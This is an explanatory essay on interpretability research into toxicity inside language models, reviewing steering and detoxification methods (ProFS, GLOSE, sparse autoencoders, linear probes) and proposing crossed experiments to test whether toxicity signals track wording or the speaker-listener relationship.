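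Suppose a model's hidden states had just two numbers, the first for how rude the wording is and the second for how hostile the speaker is. Real hidden states are never this simple. The driver's "You absolute idiot" produces (4, 2), and the same words from Maya's friend produce (4, 0). "How brave of you to wear that", said to humiliate a colleague, produces (1, 2), and a host's "Thank you for coming" produces (1, 0).

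In ordinary comments, rudeness and hostility go together, so the toxic texts might average (4, 2) and the others (1, 0). The direction is then (3, 2). A second researcher compares hostile insults with polite rewrites that keep the hostility, and gets (4, 2) − (1, 2) = (3, 0). A third compares insults between strangers with the same insults between friends, and gets (4, 2) − (4, 0) = (0, 2). The three directions give the four remarks these scores:

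| Remark | Ordinary comments, *v* = (3, 2) | Polite rewrites, *v* = (3, 0) | Same words, different relationship, *v* = (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver: "You absolute idiot" | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| Friend: "You absolute idiot" | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Colleague: "How brave of you to wear that" | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Host: "Thank you for coming" | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The model is the same in every column, and it always represents the speaker's hostility. But the friend's joke scores well above the colleague's put-down on the first direction, and the friend and the driver get the same score on the second. Only the scores on the third direction match how offensive the remarks are. If the model had represented no hostility, the third subtraction would have given (0, 0).

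Many detoxification methods use pairs of texts, one toxic and one harmless, because subtraction removes whatever the two have in common. According to *GloSS over Toxicity* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2025), one of these methods, ProFS, assumes that the hidden state of a toxic text is the sum of a part for very common words, a toxic part, a part for context and some noise. It also assumes that the harmless text has the same context part and no toxic part, so subtracting one hidden state from the other cancels the context.

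"Context" here mostly means the topic, but if both texts in a pair have the same speaker and hearer, the subtraction also removes whatever the model represents separately about their relationship. A method designed to isolate toxicity may therefore discard some of what makes a remark offensive.

ProFS finds the main directions in these differences at each layer and removes them from the model's weights. Duan and colleagues tested it on 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that tend to draw toxic continuations, and scored the continuations with Detoxify. The average toxicity score fell from 0.48 to 0.27 for GPT-2 Medium and from 0.43 to 0.30 for Mistral 7B. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 29.7 to 32.5 for GPT-2 Medium and from 7.5 to 8.0 for Mistral 7B.

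### Projection onto the vocabulary

At the top of the stack, a model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix *E*, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, to get a score for each token that could come next. The same multiplication works for any direction *u*:

$$r = E u$$

The tokens with the highest values in *r* are those that the direction would make more likely if added to the final hidden state. Researchers can use these tokens as a quick, readable label for the direction. In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) did this with a probe they had trained on comments from a Jigsaw competition. The probe classified the comments with more than 94% accuracy. For GPT-2 Medium, nearly all its top tokens were obscenities.

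A direction's top tokens show which words it promotes, not which situations activate it. A direction for "the speaker despises the hearer" might promote no particular word, since people can express contempt with almost any word, including "brave". Its top tokens could look like nonsense, and a researcher reading them would probably overlook the direction.

GloSS, the method in the 2025 paper, builds this risk into its procedure. It starts with the differences between toxic texts and their harmless partners, measured at the output of the small network in each layer. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the directions that account for most of the variation, yields several candidates per layer. GloSS then projects each candidate *v* onto the vocabulary, takes its top *m* tokens *T<sub>v</sub>*, and counts how many are on a list *B* of bad words:

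$$\text{tox\_score}(v) = \frac{|T_v \cap B|}{m}$$

If six of a direction's top ten tokens are on the list, it scores 0.6. GloSS keeps the candidates that score well above the average and merges them into a small set of shared directions. Finally, it edits the output weights *W* of the small networks:

$$W' = (I - P)\,W$$

*P* picks out the part of a vector that lies along the toxic directions. Subtracting that part keeps the small networks from adding it to the hidden states. In the two-number example, removing the direction (1, 0) turns the driver's (4, 2) into (0, 2), which eliminates the rudeness but leaves the hostility unchanged.

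Duan and colleagues remove a set of shared directions because deleting individual "toxic" components had little effect. In the 2026 paper, switching off the 500 most toxic components lowered the toxicity score by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in a small Qwen3 model, since the remaining components could combine to produce the same words. Removing the shared directions with GloSS lowered the score from 0.48 to 0.21 in GPT-2 Medium and from 0.43 to 0.27 in Mistral 7B, and raised perplexity about as much as ProFS did. The removed directions made up about 1% or less of the hidden state's dimensions.

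The 2026 version, which its appendix calls GLOSE, keeps the word list. Duan and colleagues tested it on six models and also ran it without the ranking step that uses the list:

| Model | Toxicity before | GLOSE without word-list ranking | GLOSE | Perplexity before | Perplexity with GLOSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.471 | 0.283 | 0.262 | 11.85 | 14.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 | 0.298 | 0.253 | 10.60 | 11.38 |
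| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 | 0.248 | 0.214 | 9.67 | 10.14 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.453 | 0.304 | 0.283 | 13.24 | 14.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.427 | 0.305 | 0.245 | 9.71 | 11.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.424 | 0.267 | 0.228 | 15.76 | 17.37 |

GLOSE needs only 500 pairs of texts and no retraining, and it raises perplexity by 5% to 18%. Removing random directions did not usefully reduce toxicity, so the choice of directions matters. The layer where editing starts also matters. In the 2025 tests, Mistral 7B's perplexity was 9.7 when the edits began at layer 3 and 231.7 when they began at layer 2.

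Self-Examination, a much simpler method, did about as well on two of the models. The model checks its own output for harm, tries again if it finds any, and refuses if the problem persists. This lowered the score to 0.243 for Qwen3-8B and 0.248 for Llama 3.1 8B, with almost no change in perplexity. The method relies on the model's own judgment, so it doesn't require finding a direction.

Without the word list, GLOSE still achieved 67% to 90% of its full reduction on these prompts, so the method's focus on swearing does not come only from the list. The pairs of texts already supplied directions that lower Detoxify's score, and the list mainly helped to discard noisy ones.

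Duan and colleagues kept these directions because their top tokens were on a list of bad words, which almost guaranteed that the directions would match profanity and sexual terms. They still take this match as strong evidence that GLOSE captures "the semantic core of toxicity".

They also conclude from the projections that the lowest and highest layers have little capacity to represent toxicity. In GPT-2 Medium, the first layer's direction produced words such as "Painter" and "proper", and the last layer's produced mostly single letters, punctuation and common words. This conclusion seems to conflict with the first-layer features that Palit and colleagues traced in Gemma, and with the probing results of Waldis and colleagues, who found toxicity strongly encoded in the lower layers. More likely, early layers encode toxicity in a form that doesn't correspond to words in the output vocabulary.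 If so, a method that discards directions because they don't produce recognisable bad words can discard information about toxicity, and perhaps about offense as well.

Some methods take their direction from the vocabulary. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) derives a toxic direction from the output matrix and subtracts it at different points in the model. Subtracting more of it lowers toxicity but raises perplexity. In GPT-2, subtracting at the input to attention removed 2.2 times as much toxicity as the original method, which targeted individual attention heads. In a model with 8 billion parameters, subtracting at that point had almost no effect and subtracting at the output of the small networks worked best, so developers can't simply copy the settings from one model to another.

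In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid focusing on single words. They argue that toxic meaning often emerges only from a whole continuation, and that directions based on averages may predict toxicity without causing it. In their method, a model continues 2,000 prompts and a classifier scores each complete continuation for toxicity. They then delete one token at a time and mark a token as toxic if deleting it lowers the score by more than a set amount. For each marked token *y*, they compute the change in the final hidden state *h* that would most increase the token's probability.

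This brings the method back to single words. If the model's output step is a plain multiplication by *E*, the change works out as

$$\nabla_h \log p(y) = e_y - \sum_{k} p(k)\, e_k$$

where *e<sub>y</sub>* is the row of *E* for the marked token and the sum is the average of all the rows, weighted by the probability the model gives each token. The directions that Singh and colleagues extract are therefore built from the vocabulary entries of words that the classifier blamed. In "You absolute idiot", deleting "idiot" would presumably lower the score a lot. "How brave of you to wear that" would start with a low score, and no single deletion could lower it much, so it would contribute nothing. As a way to reduce toxic output, the method works well. It cut Detoxify scores by 38% for Mistral 7B and 34% for a fine-tuned version, and took a further 8% to 20% off when added to existing methods, with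 similar fluency.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without any definition of toxicity. It takes a hidden state *x*, turns it into a much longer list of features *f*, and tries to rebuild the original from them:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here *σ* is a function that sets most of the features to zero. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction from few active features, which encourages each feature to stand for something specific. Each feature has its own column in *W*<sub>dec</sub>, which researchers can use as a steering direction. Since training involves no toxicity labels, the features could in principle include one for contempt and another for friendly teasing. Any preference for rude words enters when someone decides which features count as toxic.

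In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) chose toxicity features by feeding the model a sequence of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms. They noted the five features that fired most strongly and the ten that fired on the most tokens, then checked each feature's description by hand and dropped the irrelevant ones. Each approach left three to eight features per layer, out of about 25,000 in GPT-2 Small and 16,000 in Gemma-2-2B. A feature for contempt is unlikely to fire on a bare list of swear words, because the list has no speaker and no target.

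Setting the chosen features to zero lowered the average toxicity score by about 0.14 in GPT-2 Small and 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma. A more forceful method, subtracting one feature's direction from the hidden states at every token, brought GPT-2 Small's toxicity close to zero, but only at strengths that made nearly all of its output incoherent. Gemma's score fell to 0.11 at the highest strength, with its fluency largely intact. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed in either model, apart from a drop of about 6% on one reading test for GPT-2 Small.

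In a larger SAE for Gemma, with 65,000 features, the single toxic feature split into several narrower ones. Steering with the best of these left toxicity 0.062 higher on average than steering with the smaller SAE. Subtracting the narrower features together removed most of that difference. So even for plain profanity, "the toxicity feature" depends partly on how finely the SAE divides concepts.

The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, used labelled examples in place of a list of terms. *Qwen-Scope* is a set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, and one of its applications is detecting toxic text in 13 languages. A feature counts as firing on a text if it is active at any token. The team ranked features by how much more often they fire on toxic texts than on clean ones:

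$$\Delta_f = P(f \text{ fires} \mid \text{toxic}) - P(f \text{ fires} \mid \text{clean})$$

A feature that fires on 70% of toxic texts and 5% of clean ones scores 0.65. The scoring uses no word list, but features for swearing will still rank highest if swearing most often distinguishes the toxic texts from the clean ones. Suppose a contempt feature fires on 30% of the toxic texts, including all the politely worded ones, and on 2% of the clean ones. It scores only 0.28 and could easily be left out, since the team kept at most ten features per layer.

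The detector then labels a text toxic if any chosen feature fires at any token. This rule can mislabel banter, whatever the features represent. If a feature fires at "idiot" in "'You absolute idiot,' said her oldest friend, and they both laughed", the detector labels the text toxic, and nothing in the hidden states at later tokens, such as "friend" or "laughed", can reverse that decision.

The simple rule works very well on ordinary English examples. Its F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most toxic texts and raises few false alarms, exceeded 0.90 for both models tested. Once the SAE exists, the rule needs little labelled data, as a tenth of the data gave about 99% of the performance. The Qwen Team used these features to classify text, so it gives no figure for reducing toxic output that could be compared with the other methods.

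To test whether the features follow the vocabulary of one language or something more abstract, the team also chose features using English texts and tried them on the other languages. They transferred well to Russian and French and less well to Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. The features therefore respond to more than English spelling, but not necessarily to hostility. A feature for the meaning "stupid person" would also work across languages, and it would fire whether the speaker was a friend or a stranger.

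### When removing rude words is the goal

A feature selected because it responds to bad words is certain to respond to them, so that response tells us very little about the rest of the model. Goyal and colleagues set aside thousands of Gemma's features without checking whether any of them distinguishes teasing from abuse, because their project didn't require it. The selection also doesn't show that the chosen features ignore context. A feature that fires on a list of insults might fire less strongly on an insult between friends, and researchers would have to test it on both kinds of text to find out.

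A good defence of selecting by words is that these methods mostly aim to stop models from producing profanity. A company that doesn't want its customer-service bot to swear doesn't need to account for banter between friends, because the bot and the customers aren't friends. If a swear-word detector occasionally suppresses a harmless joke, it does the company little harm.

Goyal and colleagues define toxicity as English profanity, vulgarity and derogatory remarks, and they acknowledge that their selection may miss features for forms of toxicity that depend on context. They also checked that steering left the model's knowledge of these words intact. When they asked a steered, instruction-tuned version of Gemma about the history of a swear word or why slurs are harmful, its answers were much the same as before steering, except that some of the offensive words were garbled. They call this the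 ideal outcome, which it may be for a public chatbot, but a lexicographer might need the words to be legible.

The defence is weaker for broader claims about toxicity, partly because a method that replaces rude words with polite ones will do well on the usual test even if the insult survives. Most of these experiments scored the output with Detoxify, which was trained on the comments in three Jigsaw competitions. Goyal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between its scores and Perspective's on one set of Gemma outputs. One of the sample prompts in the 2026 paper begins "Get your head out of your..." The original Qwen3-14B completed it with "your ass", which scored 0.855. After GLOSE, the model completed it with "your posterior and get to work!", which scored 0.011.

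Another of the paper's prompts starts a news report in which a woman says that a man "shoved his hand". The original models mostly continued by describing a sexual assault, which Detoxify rated as highly toxic even though the woman is reporting it and not insulting anyone. After GLOSE, five of the six models wrote about a hand going into a bag or pocket, or reaching for a wallet or purse. This is harmless in an invented continuation, but it would be a serious fault if a model that summarises witness statements tended to turn assaults into thefts. Measuring perplexity on Wikipedia text would be unlikely to reveal that fault.

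Duan and colleagues point out that GLOSE uses its word list only to rank candidate directions, and that another signal, such as a classifier's scores, could replace it. Finding a direction for offense would probably require changing the pairs of texts as well, because the candidates come from those pairs. Pairs that hold the relationship fixed are unlikely to produce a direction that depends on it.

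## How to test whether the concept follows words or context

A direct test would keep a rude remark fixed, change who says it to whom, and measure whether the reading along a toxicity direction in the model's hidden states changes. Nobody appears to have published such a test, so the evidence on whether these signals follow words or context is indirect. Other studies have already tried most of the parts that a direct test would need.

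A few researchers have kept a message fixed and varied the relationship between speaker and listener, but they studied judgements rather than hidden states. *Your spouse needs professional help* (2023) gives the example of a teacher who asks a student, "Do you need help writing that?" The question is fine, but it may seem rude if the student asks the teacher. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), models simulated a listener's reaction to the same joke from different speakers. When the joke targeted a marginalised listener, the models penalised it least if the speaker was a friend.

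### The nearest experiments

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) ran the closest experiment on hidden states, in *The Pain Axis*. For each of 25 open models, they computed the mean hidden state for sentences about pain, including grief and humiliation, and subtracted the mean for sentences about fear, anger and neutral matters. The difference gave them a "pain" direction, which doesn't settle whether a model feels anything. They then took 60 conversations in which a user insults or belittles the model and rewrote them so that users say nearly the same things about themselves, changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot", for example.

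The table shows the average readings just before the model replies in the conversations with anger and insults. Readings are in standard deviations from the mean of a larger set of conversations.

| Direction | Insults aimed at the model | Insults aimed at the user | Neutral conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 0.58 | 0.12 | −0.36 |
| Fear | 0.59 | 0.38 | −0.74 |
| Negative emotion | 0.79 | 0.68 | −0.76 |

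When the target changes, the pain reading's rise above the neutral conversations shrinks by about half, while the negative emotion reading's rise shrinks by about 7%. Researchers who read different directions from the same models could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the models respond to context.

This test measures the pain reading, not toxicity. It also changes the target of the insult but not the relationship. Users who berate themselves may also seem distressed, and distress alone lowers the pain reading. In 19 of the 60 pairs, the rewriting changed slightly more than the target, but the other 41 alone gave nearly the same result.

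In *Emo-H2A*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead kept polite words fixed and varied the situation before them. They wanted to move a robot's face in step with a model's hidden states, and they used sarcasm to check that their readings depended on more than vocabulary. They took the readings along a direction from unpleasant words to pleasant ones. Each of their 200 pairs placed the same positive quotation after a bad situation and after a good one. In a very small Qwen model, the reading at the same positive word was 0.22 lower after the bad situation, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the reading at the final token was 0.19 lower. A larger Llama model gave similar results.

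The hidden state at a polite word changes with what came before, but it's less clear that the model represented the sarcasm. Liu and colleagues also followed each bad situation with an openly negative remark, which scored about the same as the sarcastic one. Either the model represented what the speaker meant, or the bad news at the start lowered the score regardless of what anyone said next. To separate the two explanations, both contexts would have to contain the same bad news.

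### Crossing the words with the context

Suppose Dana's presentation has just gone badly, and her colleague Priya says either "You're a disaster" or "Well, you did your best." In the hostile version, Priya has spent months trying to get Dana off the team, and the client is still in the room. In the friendly version, the two have teased each other for ten years and are alone. This gives four scenes, one for each of the linguists' combinations of wording and outcome. The presentation fails in all four, so a signal for bad news can't distinguish them.

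Write *R* for rude wording, *P* for polite wording, *H* for the hostile context and *F* for the friendly one. *RF* is then the score for the rude remark between friends. Two averages summarise the results:

$$\text{word effect} = \frac{(RH + RF) - (PH + PF)}{2}$$

$$\text{context effect} = \frac{(RH + PH) - (RF + PF)}{2}$$

The scores below are invented. The first row shows people's ratings of how offensive each scene is, and the other two show signals a researcher might find inside a model.

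| Invented scores | *RH* | *RF* | *PH* | *PF* | Word effect | Context effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's ratings | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Probe that follows words | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Signal for irony | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

For the people, the word effect is (1.10 − 0.80)/2 = 0.15 and the context effect is (1.60 − 0.30)/2 = 0.65. For the probe, they are 0.75 and 0.05. The probe nearly matches the people on *RH* and *PF*, the usual combinations in ordinary comments, so it would do very well on a standard test set. A good probe would still have some word effect, because people find rude words somewhat worse.

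The irony signal reacts strongly to two of the scenes, yet both of its effects are zero. A third average reveals it:

$$\text{misfit effect} = \frac{(RF + PH) - (RH + PF)}{2}$$

This comes to 0.80 for the irony signal, −0.05 for the people and 0 for the probe.

The effects are safer to calculate from a probe's raw score than from the probability derived from it. If friendship lowers the raw score from 6 to 4, the probability only falls from 0.998 to 0.982, and the effect seems to vanish. Raw scores have no natural units, so a probe's context effect is best compared with its own word effect.

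Berezin and colleagues propose a similar pair of tests for toxicity detectors. One keeps the words and changes the context, and the other changes the words and keeps the harm. They also suggest withholding the context to see whether the detector becomes less certain. A version with only the remark would be useful here too, because it would show whether friendship lowers the reading from its default or hostility raises it.

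If an existing toxicity probe has a small context effect, the next step is to train a second probe to distinguish *RH* from *RF*, which contain the same remark, and test it on new scenes. If the second probe succeeds, the hidden states contain information about the context that the toxicity probe does not capture.

### Where to read the hidden state

Since hidden states reflect only earlier tokens, the relationship has to come before the remark. Researchers then have to choose which token to read.

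Comparing the rude word itself across contexts is a clean test because the token stays the same. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) does this with words that have both a slang and a literal sense, reading hidden states only at that word to keep the rest of the vocabulary out of the measurement.

But the model may not have combined the remark with its context by that point. Tagliabue and colleagues wrote sentences that describe an injury but say the person feels no pain. At the final token, these scored below painful sentences in every model but above all the other controls. Their scores moved closer to those of the other controls when the researchers averaged over all the tokens. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest the model had only just processed the denial and hadn't fully integrated it. A simple remedy is to end every scene with the same neutral sentence, such as "Then the lift arrived," and take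 a reading there as well.

Averaging over all the tokens also has problems. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell rhetorical questions from genuine ones in two large models. Averages over all the tokens did no better than the last token, and on paragraphs from Reddit their results varied erratically from layer to layer, perhaps because averaging diluted the signal. In a test of offensiveness, for example, if friendship lowers the score by 0.60 at each of three tokens in a scene of 40, the average falls by only 0.045. The average also includes the words that describe the relationship, which differ between the two contexts, so it can hide a real effect of context or make a difference in vocabulary look like one.

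If the researcher reads the hidden state just before a reply, the result may depend on who is about to speak. Tagliabue and colleagues swapped the roles in their conversations, so that the assistant delivered the insults and the user was about to answer. The pain reading stayed just as high, which suggests that it applies to whoever speaks next, not specifically to the assistant. When they presented the conversations as lines from a book the user was writing, the gap between harm to the listener and suffering that the speaker describes shrank to about a fifth of its original size. A written story about Maya and her friend may therefore produce a much weaker signal than an insult aimed at the model.

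*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) found that emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 track whichever emotion is relevant at the current token. They don't continuously track how any one character feels, but the model can still recover this by attending to earlier tokens. So even if a reading at one token is the same for friends and strangers, the model may represent the difference at other tokens or layers. It makes sense to choose several tokens and layers in advance and report the results for all of them.

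### Keeping the context from becoming another word cue

Suppose a probe's score drops whenever the text contains the word "friend". The probe will show a context effect even if it has no information about who is friends with whom. Scenes that use exactly the same words can rule this out:

- Priya and Dana are old friends. Neither has met Tom. Priya turned from Tom to Dana and said, "You absolute idiot."
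- Priya and Dana are old friends. Neither has met Tom. Priya turned from Dana to Tom and said, "You absolute idiot."

A program that counts words must give both scenes the same score. In half the sets, Tom should be the friend and Dana the stranger, so that "to Tom" doesn't become a cue. Human raters would need to confirm that the insult to the stranger is worse.

Another option is to change as little of the text as possible. Sofroniew and colleagues varied only the number in the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", and the emotion readings changed with the dose. A similar test for insults could keep the insult the same and vary only whether the two people have known each other for ten minutes or ten years.

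Even with careful scenes, a probe needs a word-count baseline, a simple classifier trained on the same examples with no access to hidden states. In *False Sense of Security*, probes for malicious requests scored above 98% on data like their training data, but classifiers that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100%. On unfamiliar data, the accuracy of one probe for Gemma 3 27B fell from 100% to 16.5%. When GPT-4o rewrote the requests to be harmless but kept their structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread", the probes still classified most of them as malicious.

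Tagliabue and colleagues rebuilt their pain direction from static word embeddings, which give each word the same numbers in every sentence. The rebuilt direction still separated painful sentences from the controls fairly well. But the gap between harm to the listener and the speaker's own suffering was between −0.44 and 0.30 in the embeddings, compared with 1.03 in the language models. Because vocabulary alone can produce good overall accuracy, the contrast between contexts is better evidence of whether a concept follows words or context.

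*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) is probably the best template for the whole procedure. Its test messages come from people who share something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and want either recognition or criticism. The final part of the message is identical in both cases, and only an earlier clause shows what the person wants. Kwon wrote eight versions of that clause for each wish, trained the probe on seven and tested it on the eighth. A word-count classifier scored 48%, about chance. In a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the probe scored 74% at layer 6 and 100% at layer 24.

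When Kwon deliberately let the wording give away the answer, the probe also scored 100% at layer 6. A perfect score that early is a warning sign that the probe relies on vocabulary. The equivalent precaution for offense is to hold out insults as well as contexts, for example by training the probe on "idiot" and "moron" and testing it on "muppet".

Probes can also find patterns in noise, because a hidden state has thousands of numbers and an experiment may have only a hundred scenes. A control task measures this by giving the probe meaningless labels. When Kwon shuffled the labels, the best accuracy at the layers reported was 61%, so 61% on the real labels would not have been evidence of a real pattern. It would also help to run the crossed design on several toxicity probes. Yao and colleagues found that probes trained on different datasets could both detect rhetorical questions in the same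 texts, but the examples they ranked highest often overlapped by less than 20%.

### Jokes that hurt

In the scenes with Dana and Priya, the friendly insult is also a joke. A probe that separates *RH* from *RF* could therefore be detecting joking, whether or not the model represents that nobody was hurt. Joking and harmlessness don't always occur together. A manager can hurt a trainee by joking about the trainee's stammer after being asked to stop, and a swimmer who asks her coach for blunt feedback may not be hurt when he says, quite seriously, "That was terrible."

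Researchers could train a probe to separate hurtful jokes from harmless ones and then test it on serious remarks. Kwon used a similar test to check whether the probe for people's wishes was detecting warmth instead. Some of the people who wanted criticism wrote warm messages, and some who wanted recognition wrote neutral ones. A probe trained on the warm messages correctly classified 63% to 83% of the neutral ones, depending on the model. This beat chance but fell well short of the 100% accuracy within each group, so some of what the probe learned was specific to the tone. A probe for hurt might transfer from jokes to serious remarks just as imperfectly.

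The model might also represent both the insult and its harmlessness. In Tagliabue and colleagues' study, models describing the feeling after sentences about painless injuries tended to continue with "nothing", but "pain" was still about 50 times more probable than after ordinary sentences. A raised reading for "You absolute idiot" between friends could similarly come from the words, and it wouldn't show that the model treats Maya as hurt.

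### Whether the model uses the signal

To find out whether the model uses the information a probe detects, researchers have to change the hidden states and see what happens to the output.

Kwon found a large gap between what a probe detects and what the model does. A probe on the Qwen model's hidden states identified with perfect accuracy whether someone wanted recognition, but the model respected that wish only 65% of the time and otherwise offered unsolicited feedback. Adding the probe's direction at layer 30 raised that rate to 98%. A difference-of-means direction from layer 24, where the probe had worked best, didn't help. So if one direction fails to change the output, another direction or a later layer may still work.

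For offense, a researcher could add the direction that separates friends from strangers and ask the model whether Dana is hurt. The answer should change, but the model's answer to whether the words are rude should not. A random direction of equal size should have much less effect. Because the remark is identical in both contexts, the researcher can also use a more precise test called activation patching, copying the hidden states at the remark from the friendly scene into the hostile one. If the model then answers that Dana isn't hurt, those hidden states contained information that it uses.

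The result may be mixed. Some of the features that Palit and colleagues traced contributed to both their toxicity probe's score and the model's next token. Disabling these features lowered the toxicity score by about two-thirds and changed the next token 38% of the time.

Tagliabue and colleagues also removed the pain direction. In 24 of the 25 models, this made essentially no difference to how the model answered hostile messages. But the smallest chat model, Gemma 2 2B, began to take some of the hostility as humour. It answered "You think nothing. You feel nothing" with "That's a good one!" This happened in none of 100 replies before the change and in 26 after they removed both versions of the direction. Removing directions for fear or negative emotion, or a random one, never had this effect. The result comes from a single small model, but it suggests that an internal signal can affect whether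 a model treats a remark as an attack or as banter.

### Whose offense to measure

In the crossed design, an average human rating of 0.20 for the insult between friends could mean that everyone finds it slightly offensive, or that one person in five finds it very offensive and the rest don't mind. Researchers should therefore keep the individual ratings, and ask raters separately whether the target would be hurt and whether they would be hurt themselves.

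Berezin and colleagues write the toxicity of an event for a group as a weighted average:

$$T = \sum_a w_a\,\tau_a$$

Here *τ<sub>a</sub>* is how toxic the event is for audience *a*, and the weights *w<sub>a</sub>* add up to one. Suppose Dana would rate a remark at 0.10 and a bystander at 0.50. The total is 0.30 with equal weights, but 0.18 if Dana's rating has a weight of 0.8. The formula doesn't determine which weights are right, but Berezin and colleagues require a system to state whose interpretation it estimates.

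The target rating can also depend on the speaker's identity. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, includes each tweet twice, once with an author from the targeted group and once with an author from outside it, so the expected rating can change while the words stay the same.

Researchers can then calculate the word and context effects separately for each group of raters. If the context effect is 0.65 for one group and 0.25 for another, the average of 0.45 describes neither group, and a probe with a context effect of 0.25 may accurately represent the second group's view. Researchers can also check how well one random half of a group predicts the other half, because a probe can't reasonably be expected to agree with people more than they agree with each other.

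## What the internal signals respond to

Without a direct test, we have to rely on related experiments. Some measured toxicity inside models without varying who is speaking, while others varied the context but measured something else, such as emotion or a speaker's intention. Together they suggest that the usual toxicity signals mostly follow wording, and that models also carry information about context that those signals may not reflect.

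### Toxicity probes and single words

Waldis and colleagues ran probably the most thorough study of toxicity in hidden states. Their main analysis covers six models from the OLMo, Llama and Mistral families, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters and not yet trained to follow instructions. Each model continued 22,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, 25 times per opening. Perspective scored the openings and continuations for six attributes: general toxicity, profanity, insult, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit content.

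They then trained linear probes in four scenarios, which differ in whose hidden states the probe receives and whose score it predicts. The last column gives the highest correlation between predicted and actual scores at any layer, averaged over the models and attributes.

| Scenario | Hidden states from | Score to predict | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Prompt | Prompt | 0.83 |
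| Forward | Continuation | Prompt | 0.73 |
| Output | Continuation | Continuation | 0.72 |
| Backward | Prompt | Most toxic of the 25 continuations | 0.67 |

A correlation of 0.83 means the probe's predictions account for about 69% of the variation in Perspective's scores. The Forward result suggests that the model retains information about the prompt's toxicity while it writes. In the continuation's hidden states, the correlation takes six layers to pass 0.60, which is consistent with attention gradually transferring that information from the prompt.

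To find out how far each attribute depends on single words, Waldis and colleagues defined word sensitivity as the score of a prompt's most toxic word minus the score of the whole prompt:

$$\zeta = \max_{w \in I} t_w - t_I$$

Here *t<sub>w</sub>* is Perspective's score for the word *w* on its own, and *t<sub>I</sub>* is its score for the whole prompt *I*. Suppose "idiot" scores 0.90 alone and "My brother is such an idiot" scores 0.75. The word sensitivity is 0.15, because the rest of the sentence lowers the score. Now suppose "We know where your children go to school" scores 0.50 as a threat, and its highest-scoring word scores 0.10 alone. The word sensitivity is −0.40, because the threat comes from the words in combination.

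In the real data, the average was positive for general toxicity, profanity and sexually explicit content, but around zero or negative for insults, identity attacks and threats. The models encoded word-driven attributes more strongly, and in earlier layers, than contextual ones such as threat. Probes for sexually explicit content did best in the lower layers, while those for identity attacks peaked at layer 7. Across all six attributes, the correlation peaked in the first third of the layers and then declined, so layer 1 held about as much information as layer 23.

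This is what the lexical hypothesis predicts, but some of the pattern may come from the data and the method. Threats are rare in these prompts, with an average threat score of 0.04 compared with 0.19 for general toxicity. A probe therefore has few clear threats to learn from and would probably do worse on them even if the model represented them well. The probes also received the average of the hidden states over a whole text. At layer 1, each token's hidden state is still close to the word's embedding, so that average is roughly a list of the words used, and a probe can do well without the model's later processing.

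"Context" also has a narrower meaning here than it does in linguistics. A negative word sensitivity shows that Perspective's score depends on several words together, but those words are all in the same half-sentence. In the sample insult "Incredibly racist and stupid man", for example, "man" supplies a target for the adjectives. The measure doesn't account for whether the speaker and the man are friends.

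The more serious limit is that all the labels are Perspective scores, so the study can't show whether models represent offense that Perspective misses. Suppose a model represents "How brave of you to wear that" as cruel. Perspective would presumably give the sentence a low score, so a probe that rated it high would be counted as wrong. The 31% of variation that the best probes leave unexplained could be noise, or it could include cases where the hidden states reflect offense more accurately than the labels do.

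### Instruction tuning and missing layers

Most people use models trained further to follow instructions, and this training changes the internal signals somewhat. Waldis and colleagues compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. When the prompt was toxic, the average toxicity score of the worst continuation was 0.62 for the base models and 0.33 for the tuned ones. The tuned models' hidden states held more information about the prompt's toxicity and less about the output's. The changes were largest in the upper layers and for threats and insults, which depend less on single words.

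Tuning makes the most difference for the contextual attributes, which suggests that results from base models understate what a chat model represents. But this is limited evidence that tuned models track context, because they improved at matching Perspective's scores for threats and insults, and those scores don't account for who is talking to whom.

Among these twelve models, those that encoded more about a prompt's toxicity wrote less toxic continuations. For toxic prompts in the Forward scenario, the correlation was −0.89. But instruction tuning changes both quantities, so the correlation may largely reflect the difference between tuned and untuned models.

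Waldis and colleagues therefore looked for a causal link. They skipped one layer at a time in the base OLMo model, from layer 2 to layer 10, where the toxicity signal is strong. If the information in those layers helps the model avoid toxic text, skipping them should make the output more toxic. Toxicity rose by 2.0 points on average and by 6.2 when they skipped layer 7 (presumably on a scale of 0 to 100). Profanity rose by as much as 16.0 points, while threats rose only slightly.

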